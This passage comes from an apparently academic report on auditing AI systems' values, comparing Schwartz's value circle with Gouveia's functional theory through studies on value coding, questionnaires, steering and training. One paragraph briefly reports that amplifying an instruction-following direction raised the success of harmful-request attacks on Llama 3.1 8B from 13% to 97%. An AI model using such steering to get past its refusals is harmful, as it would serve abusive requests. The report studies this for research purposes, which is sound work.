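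The benchmark also offers some direct evidence that models' answers differ from their actions. Dong and colleagues gave four models the same items as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and report clearly different priorities between the two formats. They also prove that the formats give the same profile for every possible model only if they are equivalent, but this doesn't tell an auditor how large the gap is for the model she is testing.

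This design supports a claim about behaviour if the claim specifies the harness and the kind of task. For the care assistant, the auditor would need tasks about medicines, refusals and calls to the nurse, because a score from booking flights or editing files may not apply to care work.

### Can a language model code the answers?

Nobody can read millions of replies, so most audits use a language model to decide which value a text expresses. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues tested how well models do this in *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026). They collected 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each of Schwartz's values, and asked 21 models to name the main value in each text. They left one model out of the main analysis because it often failed to give a usable answer. The other 20 chose the expected value 68.3% of the time and included it in their top three 89.2% of the time.

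The task is hard for people too. Two annotators labelled every text, and their individual choices matched the expected value 78.1% of the time. They chose the same value for only 62.4% of the texts.

Ordinary texts are probably harder still, because the test favours clear cases. To build it, Chetvergov and colleagues had two language models label 43,165 texts, kept only the 14,516 on which both models agreed, and then mostly chose the highest-scoring ones. However, the models received only the names of the values, and definitions might have helped them.

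About half of the errors (50.9%) were between neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle, compared with the 24.4% expected from the models' general tendency to overuse certain labels. We would expect this if neighbouring values overlap. But overlap alone should produce errors in both directions about equally often, and many pairs of values were confused more often in one direction than the other.

| Value in the text | Value the models chose | How often | The reverse error |
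|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |

One-way errors are worse for an audit because they don't cancel out. Suppose an assistant writes 100 replies that express universalism and 100 that express benevolence. At the rates above, the models would correctly label 47.5 of the universalism replies and mislabel 29.5 as benevolence. They would correctly label 81.8 of the benevolence replies and mislabel only 2.9 as universalism. The audit would therefore report about 50 replies for universalism and 111 for benevolence. The assistant would seem to favour people close to the user over everyone else by more than two to one, although it expressed both values equally often.

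The auditor of the care assistant has a similar problem. Across the whole test, the coders overstated openness to change by 4.9 percentage points and understated conservation by 3.0. These errors would make an assistant look more respectful of independence than it is. The coders also mistook security for power about four times as often as expected, typically by reading protective control as dominance. A coder with this tendency might label a call to the nurse as an attempt to gain control.

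Choosing a better coder helps. Google's Gemma-4-26B was right 85.9% of the time, while a Qwen model designed for programming labelled 80% of the universalism texts as benevolence. The auditor can also have people label a sample of the assistant's replies, estimate how often the coder makes each error, and use those rates to correct the coder's totals. This works only if the sample is representative and the labellers agree reasonably well.

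#### Finding values everywhere

Chetvergov and colleagues required the models to choose a value for every text. In a real audit, the coder also has to recognise replies that express no value, such as most answers about train times.

*Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) shows how much two coders can differ when they code the same text for values. Wu and Piper collected 588 morals that people in 14 countries had drawn from summaries of novels, and 392 that GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had drawn from the same stories. Both models then coded every moral for each of Schwartz's ten values.

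| Coder | Human morals with no value | Model-written morals with no value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o labeled about 211 of the 588 human morals as expressing no value, while Gemini did so for only about 28 of them. The two models agreed on 85.3% of their yes-or-no labels, but each moral gets ten labels, so they still disagreed about one or two values per moral. The study had no human labels to compare them with, so it can't show whether Gemini assigned too many values or GPT-4o too few.

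The coders agreed better on how the values ranked by frequency (a correlation of 0.87), and both found more values in the morals that models wrote. Using one coder to compare two assistants is therefore safer than reporting what percentage of an assistant's replies express security.

Comparing models with people is riskier. Wu and Piper plausibly suggest that models state common values more explicitly than people do. But the coders were also language models, which may recognise values more easily in text like their own. The researchers had also replaced about 12% of the human morals because they resembled machine-written ones, which might have widened the gap. Human coders who didn't know which morals were machine-written could test these explanations.

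### When can an auditor speak of a lasting disposition?

Psychologists trust a measure more when a different method gives the same result. These three studies all report patterns that models share, but they differ on which values rank highest.

| Study | What the models did | Prominent values | Less prominent values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Answered survey questions | Stimulation, for most closed models | Not singled out |
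| Dong and colleagues | Carried out tasks | Security, self-direction, universalism | Hedonism, stimulation, benevolence |
| Wu and Piper | Drew morals from stories | Security, benevolence | Power, achievement, hedonism |

Stimulation ranks at the top in one study and near the bottom in another, and benevolence is prominent in the morals but not in the tasks. The studies mostly used different models, which could explain some of the disagreement. But two of them tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, and conformity was among its three highest values in the survey, seventh of ten with the basic harness and second with OpenClaw. An auditor with only one of these results could easily have reported it as the model's character.

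To claim that the care assistant has a lasting tendency to put safety first, the auditor would need similar results from questions, replies and actions. Those results should also hold when she rewords the prompts or has the patient argue back. Above all, the profile should predict behavior in new conversations. She could use it to forecast how often the assistant will call the nurse in 200 new conversations, and record the forecast before running them. The margin of error would be at most about 7 percentage points, so a forecast of 80% would clearly fail if the assistant called the nurse in only 60%. She should also compare her forecast with one based on a simple trial of 50 similar conversations. If the trial predicts just as well, the health authority doesn't need a value profile to decide whether to buy the assistant.

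Even a successful forecast would apply only to the model version she tested. Zhang and colleagues found that profiles changed between successive releases of the same model family, so the health authority should repeat the audit whenever the developer replaces the underlying model.

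## Are values in language models organised as they are in people?

Language models can reproduce Schwartz's circle when a prompt tells them which value to put first. There is much less evidence that their answers follow the circle without such a prompt, so an auditor can conclude only a limited amount from a single score.

Suppose the care assistant scores high on benevolence. If a nurse had the same score, the auditor could expect the nurse to care a little less than most people about power, because the two values are on opposite sides of the circle. If the language model's values aren't arranged in that circle, the auditor can't expect this of the assistant. It might be warm towards Tomasz and still try to control what he does.

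Even in people, the strength of one value only modestly predicts the strength of others. *Value Faces* (2026) scored the values people showed in their conversations and found an average correlation of 0.26 between neighbouring values and −0.17 between opposite ones. A conversation one standard deviation above average on one value would therefore be expected to fall only about 0.17 standard deviations below average on its opposite.

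### A circle on request

Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, gave the PVQ-RR to six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. Each model answered the questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts. The basic prompt contained only the instructions. The other four asked the model to answer as someone with a certain name, as someone of a given age, gender, job and hobby, as a character it had invented, or as someone with a particular value. Rozen and colleagues call the last a value anchor, and one example was "obeying all rules and laws".

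For each model and prompt, the researchers correlated the 19 values across the 300 runs and turned the correlations into a map. They lined it up with the human map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's study and added up the squared distances between matching points, so a total of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Prompt | Smallest gap | Median gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.92 |
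| Age, gender, job and hobby | 0.15 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Name | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.71 |
| Invented character | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Value anchor | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

If the maps were scaled in the standard way, 19 points placed at random would have an average gap of about 0.92 from the human map. GPT-4's gaps with the basic prompt were 0.92 and 0.88, so its map was hardly closer to the human one than a random map would be.

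This doesn't prove that GPT-4's values are disorganised, because a correlation depends on variation, and a model that gives almost the same answers 300 times provides very little. Rozen and colleagues report that, with the basic prompt, models either barely varied their answers or answered inconsistently on portraits of the same value. They conclude that researchers can't treat a model as an individual with coherent priorities.

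The average importance of the values was much more human-like than their organisation. For many combinations of model and prompt, the order of the 19 values correlated at more than 0.8 with the human order. So an auditor who finds a human-like ranking, with benevolence near the top and power near the bottom, can't assume that the model's values are also organised in Schwartz's circle.

Rozen and colleagues also explain why anchors produce the circle. When they anchored a model on one value, it scored that value highest, neighbouring values nearly as high, and values on the far side of the circle lowest. For every model except one version of Google's Gemma, the scores closely followed a sine wave.

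A wave like this is enough to create the whole circle. Suppose that anchoring a model at angle φ changes its score for the value at angle θ by *b* cos(θ − φ), and that the anchors are evenly spread. Across all the anchors, each value's variance is *b*²/2, and the covariance of two values is (*b*²/2) cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Their correlation is therefore

*r* = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

*b* drops out, so the circle would be equally perfect whether an anchor moved the other ratings by two points or by a tenth of a point. With ten evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at 0.81 and opposites at −1. Random variation would weaken these correlations, but a model's could still be far stronger than people's and produce a matching map, because lining up two maps compares only their shapes, not the strength of the correlations.

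The variation in this experiment also came from the researchers, who chose the anchors. The results show that a model can work out what else a person who values obedience would probably care about, but not which values the model's own answers would favour.

Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) repeated the exercise in *Teaching Values to Machines* with seven models, the PVQ-40 and ten prompts of the form "Imagine that you are a person who greatly values power". They also tried to make the simulated population more realistic. Witte and colleagues had found that up to 53% of people have no single dominant value, so one version of the study represented these people with answers the model gave without a value prompt.

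That version matched the human map best on average, scoring 82.8 out of 100, compared with 79.4 when all ten prompts had equal weight. Across all models and populations, the scores ranged from 71 to 88. Ten random points would score about 17, so every model did far better than chance. Larger models weren't consistently better. Yehudai and colleagues used only Schwartz's theory, so we can't tell whether Gouveia's hexagon would fit the same models equally well.

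### Sorting the same statements

People and models may use a rating scale differently, as Ana and Ben did in the earlier example. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having people and models sort 140 moral statements into nine columns of fixed size. The top and bottom columns held eight statements each and the middle one held 28, so nobody could put everything near the top. Thirty-five people from 22 countries completed the task, and 12 models each did it 20 times, half of them with the randomness setting at zero.

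The models' structures resembled the human one only weakly. GPT-5.1 scored highest on the main measure, with a correlation of 0.37 between its map and the human map. Because the method rotates one map to fit the other as well as possible, even unrelated maps would score around 0.1, and several models did no better. On a second measure, which compares the distances between statements, the best score was 0.18.

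People and models did the same task, but the human map came from differences between people, whom the researchers sorted into three viewpoints, while the model map came from differences between repeated runs of one model with the same prompt. Those differences between runs may be little more than random noise, and there is no reason to expect noise to match human disagreements. It would be fairer to compare the model's runs with one person sorting the statements ten times, or to compare the group of people with one model sorting the statements in the role of many different people. The low scores therefore don't contradict Rozen and colleagues' circle, which appeared when the prompts varied.

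Two smaller Qwen models produced no usable map because their ten sorts of the 140 statements were nearly identical, even with randomness switched on. This is odd, but if the list was in the same order each time, the models may have copied it.

GPT-5.1 had the opposite problem. Two of its sorts with the same prompt correlated at less than 0.5. When the researchers reworded the prompt and ran each version three times, the average orders correlated at only 0.10 when randomness was set to zero and 0.30 when it was on. Random variation between runs alone would have left a correlation of about 0.7, so the wording must have made most of the difference. This dependence on wording makes the structure a poor basis for inferring one value from another.

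### Pushing one value and watching the others

Interventions can provide the variation that repeated runs lack. If a developer makes the care assistant put more weight on security, Schwartz's theory predicts that conformity and tradition will tend to rise too and self-direction will tend to fall. The developer also has a practical reason to find out whether this happens, because an assistant that calls the nurse more often may also ignore Tomasz's wishes more often.

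Chen and Shen (2026), in *Value Alignment Tax*, built 29,568 test items from social situations in 12 countries. Each item pairs an action with a value it supports or violates. Four models judged the actions on a five-point scale before and after an intervention meant to strengthen security or weaken power, stimulation or hedonism. The intervention was usually a prompt with two, four or eight examples. One model, a small Qwen, also received further training.

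The simplest way to measure a side effect is to divide the average change in another value by the change in the target. If security, the target, rose by 0.20 and self-direction fell by 0.05, the side effect would be −0.25. But opposite changes can cancel out in an average, so Chen and Shen also check whether two values change together from one situation to the next. To calculate the "tax" on the whole system, they correlate the changes for every pair of the ten values, square the correlations, add them up, divide by ten and take the square root.

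The published figures for this tax are very small, between 0.09 and 0.16. Chen and Shen presumably left each value's correlation of 1 with itself out of the sum, because including it would make the tax at least 1. That leaves 90 correlations, counting each pair in both directions, and the tax is three times their typical size. A tax of 0.12 therefore means changes in two values typically correlate at about 0.04. Unrelated changes would produce correlations of that size by chance in a sample of about 600 situations.

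The tax also barely depends on how well the intervention works. In one test, eight examples changed the hedonism score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite by 0.83, with a tax of 0.13. In another, four examples changed GPT-4o mini's hedonism score by only 0.02, with a tax of 0.14. Chen and Shen could measure how much of the tax is noise by asking a model the same questions twice without any intervention.

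Training gave a clearer contrast. Training the small Qwen model on pairs of better and worse answers taught it to give power less weight, with a gain of up to 0.125 and a tax between 0.12 and 0.16. Training on good examples alone produced a gain of no more than 0.03, and the score moved in the wrong direction during most stages of training. The tax was slightly lower, between 0.10 and 0.13, but that is little use to a developer if the weight given to power hardly changes.

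Chen and Shen conclude that the pattern of side effects recovers Schwartz's circle, mainly because conformity, tradition and security, which are neighbours on the circle, often had the highest tax. Three values picked at random from the ten would be neighbours one time in 12, so this evidence is suggestive but not strong. The circle also predicts which correlations are positive and which are negative, but the tax for each value doesn't reflect their sign. A direct test would check whether changes in neighbouring values correlate positively and changes in opposite values correlate negatively, with the correlation falling steadily in between.

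### Intrinsic and prompted values

Schwartz's circle might also exist in the numbers a model computes as it writes. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) looked for it there in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They call a value intrinsic if a model expresses it without being instructed to, and prompted if the model expresses it in response to an instruction in the system prompt.

They took 26,334 questions that real users had asked language models and collected replies with and without a value prompt. GPT-4o mini labelled each reply by whether it expressed a given value. The difference between the model's average internal state for replies that expressed the value and its average for replies that didn't gives a direction inside the model, like the ones Liscio and colleagues used for steering. Each of Schwartz's ten values had one intrinsic direction and one prompted direction.

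The two directions overlapped for each value but weren't the same. Adding either to the model's internal state raised its score for that value on the PVQ. This table shows the average increase across five languages for Qwen2.5-7B, on the six-point scale.

| Direction added | Whole direction | After removing the overlap with the other |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | 1.74 | 0.47 |
| Prompted | 2.21 | 1.62 |

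The intrinsic direction lost most of its effect without the overlap, but the prompted direction kept most of its effect. Much of what prompting adds is similar for all ten values, and Han and colleagues suspected that it was a general tendency to follow instructions. They tested this by strengthening it in models given harmful requests and a system prompt telling them to comply. On one benchmark, the success rate of these attacks on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 13% to 97%.

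This makes the results from value prompts harder to interpret. When a model gives strongly benevolent answers after a prompt asks for benevolence, part of the effect comes from following the instruction. The same model might follow a prompt that asked for power just as closely.

Han and colleagues looked for Schwartz's circle by mapping the component that the intrinsic and prompted directions share for each of the ten values. The values fell into roughly the same groups as in Schwartz's theory. The components that distinguish prompted from intrinsic values formed no circle, which suggests that the structure reflects the meaning of the values rather than instruction-following.

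The researchers report an *R*² of 0.6 to 0.7 for the four higher-order values, but this fit is less impressive than it looks. If they compared four points with the corners of a square, random points would reach 0.5 on average. The result for all ten values is better evidence because their arrangement matched the theory significantly better than random arrangements did.

The labels may also have contributed to the circle. Chetvergov and colleagues found that when language models made errors in coding values, about half the time they mistook a value for one of its neighbours. If GPT-4o mini labelled the same replies as both benevolent and universalist, the directions for those two values would be close together regardless of which model wrote the replies.

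### Values from models' own words

All these tests start from Schwartz's list. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, instead adapted the lexical approach that De Raad and his colleagues had used on human languages. They replaced the dictionary with text written by language models:

1. One model extracted statements that imply a value from a large collection of such text.
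2. A second model named the values behind each statement.
3. The researchers removed near-duplicates and kept the more frequent names.
4. Other models scored how strongly 693 "subjects" expressed each value in their replies. The subjects were 33 language models, each with 21 different prompts.
5. A statistical method grouped values that rose and fell together.

This produced five groups: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. After the researchers removed values that fitted badly, the groups' alphas ranged from 0.72 to 0.96.

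Ye and colleagues then compared their system with two versions of Schwartz's. They also tested how well each system predicts which of two language models is safer, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

| System | CFI | RMSEA | Correct safety predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz, ten values | 0.23 | 0.11 | 74% |
| Schwartz, four higher-order values | 0.56 | 0.10 | 81% |
| Ye and colleagues, five values | 0.68 | 0.12 | 87% |

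None of the three systems describes these language models well. The new system has the best CFI, but it is far below the usual minimum of 0.90. Its RMSEA is the worst of the three, and all three RMSEAs exceed the usual limit of 0.08. In people, Schwartz's 19 values had a CFI of 0.88 in Cieciuch and colleagues' study.

The comparison also favours the new system. Although Ye and colleagues developed it on half of the data and tested it on the other half, both halves used the same collection of value words. To test Schwartz's theory, they assigned those words to his values by similarity of meaning, as judged by another program, so a poor fit could be due to the assignment or the theory. Schwartz's own questionnaire items would have been a fairer test.

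The new system also depends partly on Schwartz's theory. The 21 prompts are value anchors of the kind Rozen and colleagues used, so his theory helped create the differences between subjects that the five groups describe. This may explain why risk-taking and rule-following, which came out as opposites, look much like openness to change and conservation. Rationality, however, is new. It includes objectivity, logic and neutrality, which are plausible aims for an assistant but have no obvious place among Schwartz's ten values.

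### Where could a human-like circle come from?

A model's answers to a values questionnaire could form Schwartz's circle for at least three reasons. The model may have dispositions that support or obstruct each other, it may have learned from text which value words go together, or it may recognise the questionnaire and reproduce the pattern that psychologists expect.

Language models could plausibly recognise Schwartz's questionnaires, because the questionnaires and articles about them have been public for years. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) gives an example of GPT-4o identifying an item from a well-known personality questionnaire and naming the trait it measures. A model that can do this with the PVQ could answer consistently without having any priorities of its own. Recognition is less likely to explain Han and colleagues' map, because they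 built it from replies to ordinary questions.

*Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) used no respondents. The researchers converted the text of each PVQ-RR portrait into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then mapped the lists by similarity. The map showed a circle, with power roughly opposite universalism, and the similarities agreed substantially with those in human answers. Networks that had not been trained on text produced nothing meaningful. Since associations between the words in the portraits are enough to produce a circle, a language model that answers the portraits in a circular pattern may only be showing that it understands the words. Coelho and colleagues' human participants likewise produced a circle by judging what values mean.

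| Result | Could questionnaire familiarity explain it? | Could word associations? | Could organised dispositions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire answers form a circle after a value prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The wording of the portraits forms a circle without respondents | Possibly | Yes | No |
| Directions from ordinary conversations form a circle | Unlikely | Yes | Yes |
| The circle is weak or absent without a value prompt | Only if the prompt triggers recognition | Yes | Only if the runs vary too little to reveal it |

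Dispositions should show up in behaviour, and Yehudai and colleagues partly tested this. They gave their value-prompted models five more questionnaires and compared the correlations between values and behaviour with those in people. The agreement averaged 0.78 for choices in a charity game but only 0.39 for a scale of helpfulness. The models were still only answering questions about behaviour, and a model could infer from text that someone who values benevolence gives to charity. When they replaced the value prompt with a completed PVQ, average agreement fell from 0.59 to 0.42, and for the largest Qwen model it fell to 0.17. Much of the agreement therefore seems to depend on naming the value in the prompt, at least for some models.

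The best evidence for organised dispositions comes from a test by Han and colleagues on MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventure games that records how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Strengthening the power direction in Qwen2.5-7B increased both behaviours, while strengthening the benevolence direction reduced them. The auditor hoped to rely on this relationship, which appeared here in choices in a game rather than answers to a questionnaire.

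But this result comes from one small model whose internal state the researchers had altered. To rely on the same relationship in the care assistant, the auditor would need to see it in unsteered models, for example by checking whether those that act more benevolently also seek less power. Without that evidence, she should test separately whether the assistant tries to control patients, even if it scores high on benevolence.

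## What changes for an AI designer or auditor if the value model changes?

If an auditor has to test each value separately, she will miss any value that isn't on her list. Schwartz's list includes a value for making one's own decisions. The functional theory has no clear place for that, but it has a marker for health, which Schwartz treats as a small part of security. The auditor of Tomasz's care assistant needs to know about both values.

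### Has anyone used the functional theory on an AI system?

Probably nobody has used Gouveia's functional theory to specify or audit an AI system's values. Two searches of a preprint archive and four of the open web (one in English, two in Portuguese and one in Spanish) found no examples, but they could easily have missed a thesis or book chapter that mentions Gouveia only in passing.

Only one AI paper found for this report names the functional theory. Ye and colleagues cite it in one sentence, alongside Schwartz's, as an example of a value system that psychologists devised before collecting data, but they don't test it. The nearest result in Portuguese, a master's thesis by Couto, is about people's attitudes to AI. People opposed its development if it threatened equality, and favoured it if it benefited health, as long as it was regulated.

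The functional theory is also missing from *ValueBench* (Ren et al.), the most obvious place to look for it. *ValueBench* draws on 44 psychological questionnaires covering 453 values and traits. The questionnaires include Rokeach's list, the SVS, the 40-item PVQ and a modern edition of the Allport–Vernon survey, but not the BVS.

Adding the BVS marker for health to an audit would take little work. Ren and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo rewrite each questionnaire statement as a request for advice, gave the request to a language model, and had GPT-4 Turbo rate the answer from 0 (no) to 10 (yes). The health marker might become "Should I look after my health even when I'm not sick?"

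Every assistant would presumably say yes to that. In Gouveia and colleagues' study, Brazilian students rated existence values 6.26 out of 7 on average, the highest of the six types of value, and differed least in how they rated them. A score that varies so little between people would probably vary even less between assistants. The auditor would learn more by asking about a trade-off between health and something else, such as whether to skip a tablet that causes dizziness.

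### Three replies in two vocabularies

In this invented example, the same assistant writes three short replies. The first two are alternative answers to Tomasz, who has refused his blood pressure tablet because it makes him dizzy. The third answers the manager of his building, who wants to give the free parking spaces to tenants born in the country. A reply scores +1 for a value if it gives somebody more of what the value describes, −1 if it gives them less, and 0 if there is no clear connection. The table leaves out the zeros.

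| Reply | Schwartz's ten values | The six functional values |
|---|---|---|
| "It's your decision. I'll record that you didn't take it." | Self-direction +1, security −1 | Existence −1 |
| "Missing a dose can raise your blood pressure. Shall I ring the pharmacist?" | Security +1, benevolence +1 | Existence +1, interactive +1 |
| "I can't choose by birthplace. I can list tenants in the order they applied." | Universalism +1 | None |

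An auditor using Schwartz's theory would describe the first reply as giving up some safety for independence, while one using the functional theory would describe it simply as bad for Tomasz's health.

This difference could change how a designer trains the assistant. Suppose the designer's target is +1 for self-direction, +0.4 for security and 0 for everything else, and training favours the reply closest to the target, as in Yao and colleagues' method. The first reply, which accepts Tomasz's refusal, is 1.40 from the target and the second is 1.54, so training favours the first.

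The designer then translates her target into the functional theory. Security becomes existence, but self-direction has no counterpart and drops out. The first reply is still 1.40 from the target, while the second is now 1.17 from it, so training favours the warning even though the designer hasn't changed her mind. If she keeps the other targets at 0, she can reverse this only by lowering the target for existence below 0.25. The assistant would then also give less weight to health in conversations where nobody has refused anything.

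The third reply, in which the assistant refuses the manager's request, scores 0 on all six functional values. A reply that did what the manager wanted would also score 0, so the auditor couldn't tell the fair reply from the unfair one. On Schwartz's list, the fair reply would score +1 for universalism and the unfair one −1. A coder might count the refusal towards normative values, since one marker mentions following the social norms of one's country, but then a fair reply would earn a point only in countries whose norms support it.

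The functional theory does better on the second reply, because its score comes from a marker about looking after one's health. A +1 for Schwartz's security value could equally come from a reply about burglars or national defence. Schwartz's 19 values separate Tomasz's own safety from his country's, but still group his health with his protection from burglars. The SVS does have an item about being healthy, so an auditor who keeps the score for each item can still see health separately. It has no item about having enough food and water, which the BVS covers. That gap would matter for an assistant that advises people who can't afford to eat.

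The +1 for interactive values depends on a generous reading. The marker for social support describes getting help when one needs it, and Tomasz is offered help. None of the 18 markers describes giving help, which is most of what people want an assistant to do, so the BVS is better suited to describing what Tomasz wants than what the assistant does for him.

Gouveia can reply that researchers are free to choose other markers. Four of the markers he dropped after 2003 (self-direction, privacy, social justice and honesty) are often required in AI ethics. Restoring them would fill several gaps, but researchers would have to decide where they belong. If self-direction went back under promotion, next to power and prestige, the response that respects Tomasz's decision would raise the assistant's promotion score, and an auditor might think the assistant was encouraging people to seek status.

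### Different conflicts and different mistakes

The two theories also suggest different tests. Self-direction and security are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle, so his theory gives an auditor a reason to write test conversations in which patients refuse help. The functional theory treats existence as compatible with every other value and has no separate value for a patient's independence, so an auditor who relied on it would have less reason to test these refusals.

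On the other hand, a coder has fewer chances to confuse values when there are six instead of ten. The models in Chetvergov and colleagues' test sometimes mistook stimulation for hedonism and tradition for conformity. Neither mistake would matter under the functional theory, which groups the first pair as excitement and the second as normative values. But the models' most common mistake, confusing universalism with benevolence, would remain because the two correspond to different functional values. Schwartz's four higher-order groups remove that mistake, since both values belong to self-transcendence. An auditor who wants fewer categories can use those four groups without changing theories.

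### Values meant for machines

Schwartz's list covers more of AI ethics than the BVS does, but he developed it to describe people's values. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, 2024) examines how well the list fits research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. The paper sorts the values found in 411 papers, nearly all published between January 2019 and January 2024, under Schwartz's ten values.

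Some values didn't fit Schwartz's four higher-order groups, so Shen and colleagues added a fifth, called "Desired Values for AI Tools". Its two parts are usability, which includes accessibility and adaptability, and human-likeness, which includes transparency, autonomy and awareness.

The final list has 69 values, and only six of them are in the new group. That comparison overstates how well Schwartz's theory covered the values in the papers, because many of the other 63 are his own items, such as "clean" and "honouring of elders", which none of the papers had studied. Only 40 of the 69 have a paper listed beside them, and 34 of those 40 are under one of Schwartz's ten values. That is still a large share, although researchers who start from his list will naturally try to fit each value into it.

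A value can be on the list and still be hard to measure. The Schwartz column in the next table follows Shen and colleagues, except in the last row, which they don't cover.

| What the auditor wants to check | Nearest Schwartz value | Nearest BVS marker |
|---|---|---|
| Respect for a user's decisions | Self-direction | None |
| Privacy | Self-direction | None |
| Concern for health | Security | Health |
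| Fairness between groups | Universalism | None |
| Helpfulness | Benevolence | None for giving help |
| Honesty | Benevolence | None |
| Accuracy | Achievement | Success, loosely |
| Acceptance of oversight | Conformity | Obedience |

Honesty and accuracy are both part of telling the truth, yet they fall under benevolence and achievement, which are on opposite sides of the circle. Shen and colleagues list factuality under a third value, self-direction, although elsewhere they group it with honesty. If the assistant tells Tomasz, "I don't know whether the tablet is making you dizzy," that sentence could count towards all three values. If it started inventing explanations instead, its benevolence score might hardly fall, because it could still sound kind. An auditor who cares about honesty should therefore score it separately.

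Accepting oversight means letting the people responsible for a system inspect it, correct it or switch it off. Conformity and obedience are the closest values to this, but neither is an adequate substitute. Suppose the health authority orders the assistant to stop working while engineers repair it, and the building manager orders it to favour tenants born in the country. An obedient assistant would follow both orders. The auditor wants an assistant that follows the first and refuses the second, and she can't identify one from a single obedience score.

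Shen and colleagues mark obedience as a value that none of the papers covered, though researchers may have studied oversight under another name. Shen and colleagues also mark health as unstudied, even though they cite work on mental health as an example of research on conservation values.

Another approach is to start from what assistants write. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) identifies values in real conversations with language models and arranges them in a hierarchy. This approach can find values specific to an assistant's work that psychologists wouldn't think to ask people about, but it misses any that don't come up in the conversations. If no user tries to correct or stop an assistant, for example, its conversations won't show whether it would accept this.

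The auditor can also start from the developer's own rules, such as the documents Anthropic and OpenAI publish about how their models should behave. For each requirement, she could write down the nearest value and what that value leaves out, as in the table. Any requirement without a close match needs its own test, whichever theory she uses for the rest.

### Training the same model with two value lists

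Ye and colleagues came closest to directly testing what happens when a developer changes the value model, although their alternative to Schwartz's model was their own five-value system. They took pairs of replies in which people had preferred one to the other and searched for the value profile closest to the preferred replies and furthest from the rejected ones. They then trained a language model to write replies that matched this profile. In the results below, the scorer is the program that identifies which values a reply expresses.

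| Value list | Scorer | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's ten | Made for Schwartz's values | −1.52 | 2.15 |
| Schwartz's ten | Works with any values | −1.40 | 2.13 |
| Ye and colleagues' five | Works with any values | −1.26 | 2.16 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their list represents human preferences better, but the evidence is weak. Helpfulness hardly changed. Harmlessness rose by 0.14 with the new list, but it differed by almost as much, 0.12, between the two scorers with Schwartz's list. The first row comes from an earlier study, so other differences may have contributed to the 0.12 difference. (Ye and colleagues describe −1.26 as the "lowest harmlessness", but it is the highest of the three figures, so they presumably mean the least harm.)

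The choice of scorer may therefore matter about as much as the choice between two broad lists of values, at least when results are averaged over many kinds of question. An average can also hide poor results on the cases that matter most to a particular designer. An assistant using a list that omits independence might do well on general questions and still override Tomasz.

### Convenience and merit

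Designers and auditors have good practical reasons to start with Schwartz's theory. His questionnaires exist in dozens of languages, and researchers can compare an AI model's answers with those of large human samples. Developers can also use existing labelled data. Ren and colleagues mention ValueEval, a benchmark that pairs arguments with values taken mostly from Schwartz's work.

A dictionary of words associated with Schwartz's values already exists. *What does ChatGPT return about human values?* (2023) used such a dictionary to assess ChatGPT's output without human coders, but warns that faults in the dictionary could explain some of the patterns it found. Anyone using the functional theory would have the BVS and the human studies behind it, but would need to build most of the AI tools.

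Schwartz's theory is widely used, but this does not show that its values suit AI systems. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of psychological tests for language models, finds that the theory is the most widely used for studying models' values, but also identifies a need for approaches tailored to models. Shen and colleagues chose the theory partly because earlier research on language technology had accepted it. *VISA* (2026), which describes a method for adapting a model to a person's values, introduces the theory as one of the most widely used in cross-cultural psychology and related fields.

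A popular theory can stay in use even when a better one is available, because each study that uses it adds data and makes it more convenient for the next. *Instantiation of Human Values in Image Generation* (2026) gives a better reason for using Schwartz's theory, which is that researchers have documented a stable structure of values in more than 80 countries. But that structure was found in people, so a designer can't use it to determine whether ten human values cover what an image generator should do.

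Comparability is also a weaker advantage than it looks. Shared names make results easier to put side by side, but two audits that both report a score for stimulation may measure different things if they use different questions and coders.

Researchers could test with little effort whether the functional theory works better than Schwartz's. They could sort Yao and colleagues' labels for specific values into Gouveia's six groups, set aside the labels that don't fit, and check which theory's grouping better predicts how an assistant behaves in new conversations.

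This works only if researchers have kept the specific labels. If a dataset records only that a reply expressed security, nobody can tell later whether the reply was about Tomasz's health or his country's borders. A designer or auditor who starts with Schwartz should therefore store labels such as health, honesty and privacy separately, so she can regroup them if another model proves more useful.

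## Can a map of what people value say what an AI system ought to value?

A developer can't determine what an AI system ought to value from a map of human values alone. The map describes what people pursue, which includes some things that would be harmful for an AI system to pursue. The clearest example is power, which Schwartz lists among his ten values and Gouveia uses as a marker of promotion. Both include power because people want it, so its inclusion doesn't show that people should want it.

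### The missing premise

Suppose the developer of Tomasz's care assistant argues that people value power, at least a little, and that the assistant should therefore value it a little too. Her premise reports a fact, but her conclusion gives an instruction. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call this step the naturalistic fallacy, a name that the philosopher G. E. Moore coined in 1903. They state the rule it breaks as

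(*Nc* and *Gc*) → *Np*.

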